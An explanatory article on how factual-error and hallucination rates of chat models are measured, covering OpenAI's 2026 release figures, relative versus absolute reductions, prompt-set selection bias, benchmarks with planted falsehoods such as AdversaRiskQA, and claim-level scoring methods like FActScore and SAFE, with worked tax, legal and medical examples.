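# Factual-error rates of chat models on financial, medical and legal prompts: how they are measured and why they vary with sources

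## What a factual-error rate measures

A factual-error rate is the share of a chat model's answers, or of the individual statements in them, that are found to be false when checked. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, publish these rates when they release a new model, and universities and outside testers publish their own. Questions about money, health and law get particular attention because people act on the answers, and a wrong dose or a missed deadline can be hard to undo.

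On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released two updated models in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol went to Plus and Pro subscribers, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, became the default for Free and Go users. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares them with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model both replaced, in OpenAI's internal evaluation on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna, and 68% less common with Sol, than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

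To interpret those percentages, a reader needs to know which prompts OpenAI used, what it counted as an error, who or what judged the answers, which sources the model and the judge could look up, and the old model's error rate. Some of this information is in OpenAI's system card, the technical document that a developer publishes alongside a model. The card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes the prompts as difficult and the judge as a language model with web access. It does not state whether the tested models could also search the web, and it shows the old model's error rate only in a chart.

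### Claims, errors and hallucinations

A model asked about the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) might answer that a healthy adult can take up to 1,000 mg at a time, should leave at least four hours between doses and should not exceed 4,000 mg in 24 hours. This answer contains three claims, meaning statements that can each be checked separately. If the model had given the daily limit as 6,000 mg, two claims would be right and the third would be a factual error.

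A factual error is a checkable statement that is false, or that was already out of date when the model gave it. Outdated statements matter a great deal in law. For example, Florida gave people injured by someone else's negligence four years to sue until March 2023, when it cut the limit to two years. A model that tells someone hurt last month that they have four years is repeating the old rule, and a person who relies on that answer can lose the right to sue.

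A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI treats hallucination and factual error as near synonyms, and calculates its rate of "factual hallucinations" by counting factual errors. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classes a wrong answer that admits doubt as an error and keeps "hallucination" for unsupported facts that the model presents as real. If four years is wrong, "I'm not sure, but I think you have four years" would count only as an error, while "Many people believe you have four years" would count as a hallucination. The same answers can therefore have a lower hallucination rate than error rate.

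Statements that nobody can check are harder to score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes text that contradicts established knowledge from text that looks factual but that no real-world evidence can confirm, and counts both as hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) formally defines a failed response as one containing statements that contradict a set of true ones, then also counts unverifiable information if the model offers it as fact. If a model invents a court judgment, for example, probably no source contradicts it outright, because people rarely publish a page to record that a case never took place. The grader, meaning the person or language model that decides whether a claim is correct, searches for the case, finds nothing, and has to choose between "false" and "could not verify", and the error rate depends on that choice.

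Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. If a tenant asks how long they have to sue a landlord without naming a country, a model that replies that it cannot tell without knowing the country has sensibly abstained. *HalluScore* would count a bare "I don't know" as an error, but a count of responses with at least one false statement would not include it, because it asserts nothing false. A developer could lower a rate based on such a count by training a model to answer less often, and readers could not tell this from the rate alone.

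Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a database, for the model to use in its answer. OpenAI links the August improvement to this step, writing that the new Sol should make fewer mistakes "by better using the sources it finds". Grounding is agreement between an answer and the documents the model received, whether or not those documents are right. For example, Britain's annual tax-free allowance for capital gains fell from £6,000 in 2023–24 to £3,000 in 2024–25. If someone asks about 2024–25 and retrieval brings up a guide from the year before, an answer of £6,000 is grounded but wrong. The model could still give the correct figure from memory, but that answer would not be grounded.

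Researchers often discuss grounding under the name "faithfulness", but they disagree about what it covers. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which differ when the source is mistaken. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two separately. Its example of unfaithfulness is a summary saying that the FDA, the American drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said the agency approved it in 2019. The article is correct, so the summary is both unfaithful and false, and the example doesn't show how the two differ. The same paper acknowledges that the field's categories overlap and that researchers are still working them out.

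### Faults that a fact check can miss

An answer can do harm without containing a false statement. It can omit something important, as when a model correctly tells someone with a heavy cold that the daily limit for paracetamol is 4,000 mg but doesn't mention that many cold remedies contain the same drug. It can also give bad advice based on accurate facts. For example, a model might describe a company's accounts correctly and then recommend that a retired person put all their savings into its shares.

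Faulty reasoning is harder to separate from factual error, because a bad step often leads to a false statement. A model that knows Florida's two-year period and the date of an accident but adds them incorrectly will give a false deadline, which a fact check should catch. But checking the deadline won't reveal bad reasoning that happens to produce the right date.

Definitions differ on when an omission counts as a factual error. *HAD* (2025), which builds hallucination detectors on a detailed taxonomy, counts omitting key details as a "factual inference error" when it leads to facts being presented incorrectly, and puts confusion between time periods in the same category. Under that scheme, a grader might well mark the paracetamol answer as an error, while a grader who checks one statement at a time would pass it.

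Other tests measure quality more broadly. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to assess performance and safety on health questions, scores answers against a list of criteria, so an answer can earn points for what it includes. On its scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI reports 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 55.0 for the August version of Sol. On HealthBench Professional, a companion test for clinicians' uses, the score rose from 38.4 to 54.0. Neither increase can be converted into a reduction in factual errors. A longer answer has more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, an effect for which OpenAI adjusts the scores, but it also has more chances to include something false.

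### Relative and absolute change

A relative reduction is the fall in a rate divided by the old rate, while the absolute change is the fall itself, in percentage points. A fall from 50% to 20% and a fall from 1% to 0.4% are both relative reductions of 60%, but the first leaves errors in one answer in five and the second in one answer in 250. Answers with a 20% error rate are a poor basis for deciding how much medicine to take.

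Here are OpenAI's two percentages applied to three invented old rates.

| Old share of responses with an error | After a 62% reduction | After a 68% reduction | Faulty responses avoided per 1,000, at 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 16% | 340 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 68 |
| 1% | 0.38% | 0.32% | about 7 |

The percentages also make Luna and Sol look closer than they are. On these prompts, Luna produces 38% as many faulty responses as the old model and Sol produces 32%, so Luna produces nearly a fifth more than Sol.

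OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts and warns that the rates do not describe everyday use, so even the absolute rate on such a test would not measure an ordinary user's risk of encountering a factual error.

An earlier release shows how much the reported reduction in errors depends on the comparison. According to Aigazine, a news site summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. Aigazine also reports that the rate of false claims fell from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 to 0.8% for GPT-5.2, which is a relative reduction of 47% and an absolute reduction of 0.7 percentage points.

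The August figures also depend on their baseline. Van Weelie (2026) points out in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that OpenAI compared the new Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, not with the version of Sol released in July. The 68% therefore cannot show how much the August update itself added. It does match the change for people who use ChatGPT for ordinary conversation, because they previously had GPT-5.5 Instant.

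The unit is also easy to misstate. The same post opens with the claim that Sol makes "about 68% fewer factual errors", although it gives OpenAI's wording correctly further down. The 68% drop was in the number of responses with at least one error. If 50 answers in 100 used to contain one error each and 16 now contain three each, the number of faulty answers has fallen by 68%, but the number of errors has fallen only from 50 to 48.

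Error reductions from successive releases can't safely be multiplied together when they were measured differently. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and found that it makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a report on the Newsroom America site. Halving what remained after a 68% fall would give a total reduction of 84%, but that figure is unfounded and possibly wrong. The September result comes from a different set of prompts, counts mistakes rather than faulty responses as worded, and may start from a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also keep changing. By 24 November, OpenAI had launched a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ChatGPT's Chat tab, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para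 conversaciones cotidianas* (2026).

### Why answers about money, health and law are hard to grade

A grader can easily check a statement about the capital of Peru in an atlas, but a statement about a limitation period is true only for a certain place and time. Florida's two-year period covers negligence claims that arose after the new law took effect on 24 March 2023. For someone hurt a month before that, the period was still four years. A grader needs the dates of both the injury and the answer, and then has to find the version of the law that fits both. Web pages that still give the old rule make this harder.

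Location raises a different problem, because users leave it out. A person generally has six years to sue over a simple breach of contract in England and five in Scotland. If someone asks "how long do I have?" and the model answers "six years" without naming a country, the grader must decide whether the unstated assumption is a factual error, and careful graders could disagree. OpenAI lists assumptions among the things the updated Sol should get wrong less often, along with dates, numbers, sources and rules.

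Whether a claim is true can also depend on the user's circumstances. Britain's personal allowance, the income a person can receive before paying income tax, was £12,570 in 2025–26. It falls by £1 for every £2 of income above £100,000, reaching zero at £125,140. "Your allowance is £12,570" is therefore true for most taxpayers but false for someone with an income of £130,000. Similarly, the paracetamol ceiling of 4,000 mg a day can be too high for an adult with liver disease or a very low body weight. The grader sees only the conversation, so if the user never mentioned their income or health, the grader may be unable to tell whether the claim was true for them.

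Experts also disagree. Since 2017, American cardiology guidelines have defined high blood pressure as starting at 130/80, while NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, uses 140/90 for readings taken in a clinic. A model that tells a patient with a clinic reading of 134/84 that their blood pressure is high is right by the American threshold but wrong by the English one. Appeal courts have likewise split on some legal questions, and much financial guidance depends on forecasts that nobody can check at the time. A grader that has to mark every claim true or false will count some of these disputed claims as errors and others as correct, depending on which authority it consults.

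## How the choice of prompts shapes the result

A chat model's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it. A model that almost never misstates the standard dose of paracetamol may often be wrong about how the drug interacts with a rarer medicine, so a tester can get a low or high rate from the same model by changing the questions. Testers build their prompt sets, the fixed collections of questions or conversations given to each model, in several ways, and the resulting rates describe different populations of prompts. They can sample real conversations, collect conversations in which users reported errors, ask experts to write hard questions, or plant a false statement in the question itself.

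### Where the prompts come from

A random sample of real conversations comes closest to measuring what users experience. If a company draws 1,000 conversations from last month's traffic and finds errors in 20 replies, roughly 2% of that month's replies contained an error. This figure covers everything people use a chatbot for, including poems and spreadsheet formulas. Testers interested in facts usually keep only the conversations in which users ask for facts, so their rate describes only those conversations.

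Random samples of conversations are poorly suited to tracking progress because they contain few errors. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 conversations yield about ten faulty replies. A new model that halves the rate yields about five, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 prompts hard enough that the old model errs 40% of the time, halving the rate would reduce the number of faulty replies from about 400 to about 200, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

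Conversations that users have flagged are an easy source of hard prompts. An error rate on such a set describes cases in which an earlier model made a mistake and the user noticed and reported it. People readily spot a wrong date for an event they attended, but they are much less likely to spot a wrong limitation period, since they usually asked because they didn't know it. Flagged sets therefore probably contain too few of the errors that do the most damage in law and medicine, and they may contain some correct answers that users wrongly disputed.

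Experts can write questions that target hidden errors, but the error rate then reflects what those experts consider hard, and nobody knows how often real users ask similar questions. A good expert-written set makes up for this by including people's scores on the same questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes one such test in biology, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each, and 12 other experts took the test. The 80th-percentile score among those 12 was 36.4%, so the questions are hard even for specialists.

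Some prompt sets imitate ordinary use. HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) calls realistic, though they may not be a sample of what people actually ask. Sets with planted falsehoods imitate users who are already sure of something untrue.

### OpenAI's three sets

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) and the August versions of GPT-5.6 describe the same three prompt sets in the same words. The factuality-heavy set, which OpenAI calls its primary one, contains prompts "representative of factuality-heavy ChatGPT production conversations", meaning those from everyday use. The user-flagged set contains conversations that users of earlier models had marked as factually wrong, with identifying details removed. The high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The 62% and 68% reductions are for prompts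 of this kind.

According to OpenAI, all three sets show situations in which the model is most likely to hallucinate. They are meant to give researchers a sensitive signal over time, so the company warns that the rates don't describe everyday use. This is hard to reconcile with the word "representative" for the factuality-heavy set. Its prompts might be a fair sample of fact-heavy conversations or a selection of the hardest ones for models, and the interpretation of the rate depends on which is true.

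OpenAI has not published in detail how it selected the high-stakes prompts. In its cards, it doesn't state how many there are, how many belong to each field, who wrote them, whether they came from real conversations or what made a prompt "difficult". The May card has one sentence on the make-up of the high-stakes set, compared with several paragraphs on how experts built TroubleshootingBench.

Outside researchers complained about the same lack of detail in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a report for Fortune, quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who found "barely any details" about the hallucination test in the model's system card, not even the number of test items. That number determines how precise a rate is. If a model errs on 10% of 200 prompts, the margin of error is about four percentage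 points, and with 2,000 prompts it is a little over one. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the testing setup and the run. Variation of that size could be larger than a low error rate itself.

OpenAI has also changed its prompt sets from release to release. In March 2026 it used two for GPT-5.3 Instant, one on higher-stakes fields and one drawn from user feedback, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*. The system card for that model has no section on hallucinations and describes neither set. OpenAI used three sets in May and August, then only one for GPT-6. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination results only for user-flagged conversations, as does *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update. Neither card includes the high-stakes prompts, so readers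 cannot tell from them whether the August gains on medical, legal and financial prompts carried over to GPT-6.

### Testing a new model on an old model's failures

Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 prompts. Each gets 100 wrong, and they have 30 failures in common.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
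| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If an old and a new model each get 100 prompts wrong on the same test, including 30 that both get wrong, they are equally accurate. But if the tester keeps only the 100 prompts that the old model got wrong, the new model errs on 30 of them, which makes the error rate seem to have fallen by 70%. This smaller test leaves out the other 70 prompts that the new model gets wrong. Keeping only the new model's 100 failures would instead make the old model's error rate look 70% lower.

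Selecting prompts this way also exaggerates real improvements. If the new model fails on 50 of the 1,000 prompts, including 15 of the 100 that the old model failed, its overall error rate is half the old model's. Measured only on those 100 prompts, the reduction looks like 85%.

An unchanged model can appear to improve when it is retested only on the prompts it failed, because chat models vary their answers and may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. For example, a model that errs half the time on 200 prompts and never on the other 800 will fail on about 100 prompts in a first run. If the tester reruns only those 100, the model will fail on about 50.

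This selection effect applies to any set that testers build from past failures, including OpenAI's user-flagged conversations. Its size depends on which models failed. OpenAI says only that users of its "prior models" flagged the conversations. If those models came before both models being compared, and OpenAI generates new answers from both, the bias should be smaller because the prompts weren't chosen for either model's own mistakes. The set could still put the older model at a disadvantage if that model resembles its predecessors more closely than the newer one does.

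OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the Astra card's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. Attacking programs generated prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the low scores of two earlier models are therefore "expected". In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations will be much higher than in production, but it doesn't mention that the choice of conversations could also bias the comparison between models.

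The Astra card also measures whether a model repeats the specific error that the user flagged, and this measure is even more exposed to this problem. For example, a user might have flagged an answer that gave four years to sue over a recent injury in Florida, where the limit is two. A new model that answers "three years" has not repeated the error, so it passes on this measure even though its answer is wrong. OpenAI also reports whether the response contains any error, which would catch the mistake.

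Some evidence suggests that the bias was modest in August. OpenAI reports that Luna improved by roughly 30% on both the flagged conversations and the factuality-heavy prompts. If the bias had strongly inflated the results on flagged conversations, the improvement there should have been larger than on the factuality-heavy prompts. This reasoning holds only if OpenAI didn't also choose the factuality-heavy prompts because models had failed on them before.

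It is unclear whether this selection effect applies to the high-stakes set. Part of the 68% could come from selection if OpenAI kept the prompts that its earlier models got wrong, but not if doctors, lawyers and accountants wrote the prompts without looking at any model's answers. OpenAI describes Sol's August improvements as statistically significant, but a significance test only addresses whether chance could explain the difference on the chosen prompts, not whether the choice of prompts was biased.

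### Questions that contain a falsehood

People often state a mistaken belief when they ask a question. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when this happens in health, finance and law. The benchmark, released in January 2026, has 400 English prompts: 200 on health, 100 on finance and 100 on law. Half of each group is basic and half is advanced.

The team started from true statements. For health it used HealthFC, a collection of fact-checked medical claims, and kept only the claims that evidence supported. For law it used answers from Law Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. For finance it used textbooks, along with facts that GPT-5 generated. GPT-5 then helped turn this material into prompts that each combine a false version of a statement with a question. Human reviewers checked the items against sources. The false statement usually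 follows the words "As we know", because earlier research had found that models resist a falsehood less when the user sounds confident.

The test covered GPT-5, two downloadable OpenAI models (GPT-OSS) and three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The numbers in the downloadable models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. GPT-5-mini judged whether a reader of the answer would realise that the planted statement was false. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample of 80 prompts.

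| Model | Falsehoods corrected, all 400 prompts | Falsehoods corrected, 225 prompts that every model answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3% | 85.5% |

A different model leads in each column. On some prompts, some models returned only an empty reply, a copy of the question or a stray piece of formatting. Szelestey and colleagues first counted these as failures, then removed the 175 prompts on which at least one model had failed this way. GPT-5 had no such failures and Qwen3-Next-80B had 94, so the removal erased many of Qwen3-Next-80B's worst results. On the remaining 225 prompts, Qwen3-Next-80B leads by eight answers.

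The missing replies were also unevenly spread, with many on legal questions about police powers or detention and on health questions about pregnancy, mental health or treatment. An empty reply contains no factual error, so it makes sense to leave it out when studying false statements, but the first column is the better guide for someone who wants to know their rights during an arrest.

A model can fail this benchmark without making a factual error. One prompt asserted that the first successful human organ transplant was a heart, then asked who performed the first successful heart transplant. Only GPT-5 passed. A model that named only the surgeon, Christiaan Barnard, would have answered the question but failed because it didn't mention that a kidney transplant came first. All six models failed on a prompt that made a false claim about one financial ratio and then asked about another. Every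 model was instructed to be concise and give only essential information, which probably made such failures more common.

Szelestey and colleagues tested how planted falsehoods affected the factual accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B. They asked it the questions with and without the falsehoods, split its answers into separate facts and checked those with a web search. The answers contained an average of 7.70 correct facts with the falsehoods and 7.65 without, though the count fell by 0.80 in health and rose by 0.97 in law when the falsehoods were included. This evidence, from a single model, suggests that a model's score for correcting users is a poor substitute for its rate of factual errors.

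The benchmark may have favoured GPT-5, which helped write the prompts and was then tested on them. Some of the falsehoods that fooled the most models were debatable claims. All six models tested date from 2025, so the scores are a weak guide to the models people use now.

### The mix of medicine, money and law

Any overall rate for the three fields depends on the weights chosen for them. The percentages in the first column above are simple averages of six groups, one basic and one advanced for each field. The health groups have 100 prompts and the others have 50, so each finance or law prompt counts twice as much as a health prompt. When every prompt counts equally, Qwen3-4B's score drops from 69.3% to 66.0%.

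Larger changes in the mix of prompts can reverse the ranking of two models. Across all prompts, Qwen3-4B failed to correct 44% of the falsehoods in health, 16% in finance and 32% in law. GPT-OSS-20B failed to correct 25%, 25% and 37%, respectively. The next table applies these rates to different mixes.

| Share of health / finance / law prompts | Qwen3-4B failures | GPT-OSS-20B failures |
|---|---|---|
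| 80% / 10% / 10% | 40.0% | 26.2% |
| 50% / 25% / 25% (the benchmark's own mix) | 34.0% | 28.0% |
| One third each | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| 10% / 70% / 20% | 22.0% | 27.4% |

Qwen3-4B does far worse on a set made up mostly of health questions and better on one made up mostly of finance questions, although neither model's performance within any field has changed.

The relative reduction in errors also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose an old model errs on 20% of prompts in every field, and a new one cuts that to 4% in medicine, 10% in finance and 16% in law. With equal numbers of prompts from each field, the overall error rate falls by 50%. It falls by 71% if 80% of the prompts are medical and the rest are evenly split, but by only 29% if 80% are legal. OpenAI hasn't published the mix of its high-stakes set, so a person with a legal question can't tell from the overall 68% reduction how much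 errors fell on legal prompts.

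## From an answer to an error rate

To calculate an error rate for long answers, testers usually have a person or a language model split each answer into claims, check each claim and count the false ones. Every step involves choices that affect the rate, and one short answer is enough to illustrate most of these choices.

### A tax answer, claim by claim

Suppose someone in England asks a chat model how much tax they owe on shares they sold at a profit in June 2025. The model gives this invented answer:

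> Congratulations on the sale. For 2025–26, the first £3,000 of your gains is tax-free. Above that, basic-rate taxpayers pay 10% and higher-rate taxpayers pay 24%. You can deduct losses, as long as you report them within four years of the end of the tax year. The tax is due by 31 January 2027. You could consider spreading future sales over two tax years.

The congratulations and the closing advice contain nothing a grader can look up, so the tester drops them. The other four sentences contain six claims, some of which are unclear out of context. A grader who sees only "basic-rate taxpayers pay 10%" might think it refers to income tax, where the basic rate is 20%. The tester therefore rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.

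| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A person's first £3,000 of capital gains in 2025–26 is free of UK tax. | True |
| A basic-rate taxpayer pays 10% capital gains tax on shares sold in June 2025. | False (18%) |
| A higher-rate taxpayer pays 24% capital gains tax on shares sold in June 2025. | True |
| UK taxpayers can deduct capital losses from capital gains. | True |
| They must report a loss within four years of the end of the tax year of the sale. | True |
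| Capital gains tax on shares sold in 2025–26 is due by 31 January 2027. | True |

The 10% rate applied to shares sold before 30 October 2024, so the model gave an outdated figure, which is a factual error. One of the answer's six claims is false, so its claim-level error rate is 17%. The answer also counts as one faulty response, as it would if all six claims were false.

Splitting the answer differently changes the percentage. If the tester combines the two tax rates into one claim, one claim in five is false, or 20%. Adding four obvious claims to the original list, such as that Britain taxes capital gains, lowers the rate to 10%. If the grader instead keeps the congratulations and the advice, finds no source for either and counts both as errors, the rate is three in eight, or 38%. Claim-level rates from different testers are therefore hard to compare, even when the answers are identical.

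OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the instructions for one version of this procedure, which the company used on public prompt sets. OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, wrote each as a self-contained sentence and left out repetitions. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he is an attorney. o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. If o3 were unsure about the four-year rule in the tax answer, the error rate would be one in six if the tester kept unsure claims in the total, or one in five if the tester left them out. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which it does.

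### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

This method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people. They wanted a finer unit than the sentence, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", the team's name for claims, and checked them against English Wikipedia. The score for one answer is a simple fraction:

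FActScore = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's overall FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding abstentions. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 each to check by hand, so the team also automated the check.

Averaging the error rates of individual answers can produce a very different figure from pooling all their claims. Suppose one answer has two claims and another has 18, and each contains one false claim. Their error rates are 50% and 5.6%, which average 28%, but only two of the 20 claims, or 10%, are false. OpenAI describes its current claim-level rate as a percentage of claims across responses, which suggests pooling. If so, long answers count for more in its rate than in a FActScore.

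FActScore relies on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. Medicine and law fit them less well, because guidelines conflict and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date of approval.

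In 2024 Jerry Wei of Google DeepMind and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies. They used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics. Their grading system, SAFE, uses a language model to split an answer into claims, rewrite each to stand alone and discard those irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google, five times per claim by default, and labels the claim as supported or unsupported by the results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per answer when it handled one step at a time.

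SAFE's checks also include unverifiable statements. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that it extracted opinions, as well as trivial claims such as "Longwood House is a place". Their alternative extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to fill in missing context. In 360 comparisons, human reviewers preferred SAFE's list of claims only 26 times.

Song and colleagues also had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. The team then combined the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. The error rate in this sample is therefore 2.8% or 45%, depending on whether inconclusive claims count as errors.

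A model can get a perfect FActScore by making one safe claim and stopping. To discourage this, Wei's team introduced a measure called F1@K, which combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, a measure of how much the answer covers. If an answer has C claims, of which S are supported, and a full answer should have K supported claims, then:

Precision P = S ÷ C

Recall R = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

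F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Five of the tax answer's six claims are supported. With K set at 5, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.91. With K at 10, its recall drops to 0.5 and its F1@K to 0.63. An answer consisting of one correct claim would have perfect precision but an F1@K of only 0.18 with K at 10.

The result depends heavily on K, which has no obviously correct value. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims models made on each type of task, so adding a few long-winded models to the test could change every model's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead reports precision alongside the number of supported claims.

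### Why claims and responses can give different rankings

Most company figures use one of two rates:

Claim-level error rate = false claims ÷ all claims checked

Response-level error rate = responses with at least one false claim ÷ all responses

The response-level error rate depends on how many claims each response contains. If each of n claims has the same probability p of being false, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that makes ten claims per response, with 3% of them false, will give a response with an error 26% of the time. A model that makes five claims per response, with 4% of them false, will do so 18% of the time. The first model has the lower error rate per claim but the higher error rate per response.

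Two OpenAI releases from 2026 show this effect. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but that its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Read literally, the 23% figure is possible only if no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

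Real errors cluster in certain responses rather than occurring independently, so the response-level rate is lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes ten claims per response, with an error rate of 1% on the easiest nine-tenths of prompts and 21% on the rest. Its overall claim-level rate is 3%, as in the example above, but 18% of its responses contain an error, compared with the 26% that the formula predicts.

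Errors cluster partly because models are much less accurate on some subjects than others. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims can also share a mistaken premise. If a model gets the tax year wrong, it may give the wrong allowance, tax rates and payment deadline in the same answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether one error leads to others in biographies by GPT-4o. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect didn't extend beyond that next claim. When the team put false information into the first sentence, the rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% for the original. Early errors therefore don't seem to cause a growing number of later ones. But the team measured the correlation relative to each biography's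 own error rate, so it can't show whether some biographies contain far more errors than others. The parts of a biography also depend on each other less than the steps of a tax calculation do.

### OpenAI's August 2025 figures

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published both kinds of rate for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's chart. The last is calculated from those figures using the formula for independent errors, assuming that every response has the average number of claims.

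| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Predicted share of responses with any incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. All four models are now out of date, but the figures are still useful because OpenAI published both absolute rates and the number of correct claims.

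OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in the claim-level rate, but only major ones in the response-level rate. The figures imply that o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per response on average, but only 22% of its responses contained a major error. Clustering probably explains part of the gap between 22% and the predicted 70%, and the exclusion of minor errors explains the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

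OpenAI does not define "major" in the card, and the same error can be more serious for one user than for another. Suppose a model says that Britain's tax rates on share profits changed on 31 October 2024, when they actually changed a day earlier. The error makes no difference to someone who sold shares in June 2025, but someone who sold them on 30 October 2024 could underpay.

The ranking of o3 and GPT-4o depends on which error rate is used. o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims, but more of its responses contained a major error. It also made more claims per response, about 8.8 compared with 7.8. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them, and OpenAI's chart has no error bars.

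The share of incorrect claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. Part of the difference between these drops comes from gpt-5-thinking making about 15% fewer claims per response. If major errors per claim had also fallen by 65%, then with 15% fewer claims the share of responses with a major error would have fallen by roughly 70%. Major errors must therefore have fallen faster than minor ones or become more concentrated in a few responses.

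These rates are hard to compare with later ones. In August 2026, OpenAI counted responses with at least one factual error of any kind, which should give a higher rate than counting only major errors in the same responses. Even the rate for major errors can differ between reports. GPT-5 Thinking's was 4.8% in this chart but 7.3% in the figures that Aigazine later reported from the GPT-5.2 card, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader or the model.

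### Answer length

Longer answers contain more claims, and the extra claims tend to be less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of claims were supported at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the 500-word biographies contained nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as the 100-word ones. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of things other than people, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

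The team's explanation is that the model runs out of its most reliable information and then adds less reliable details. To test this, they compared 400 words on a single part of someone's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the answer covered two parts. Putting a long text before the tested passage made almost no difference, so length itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

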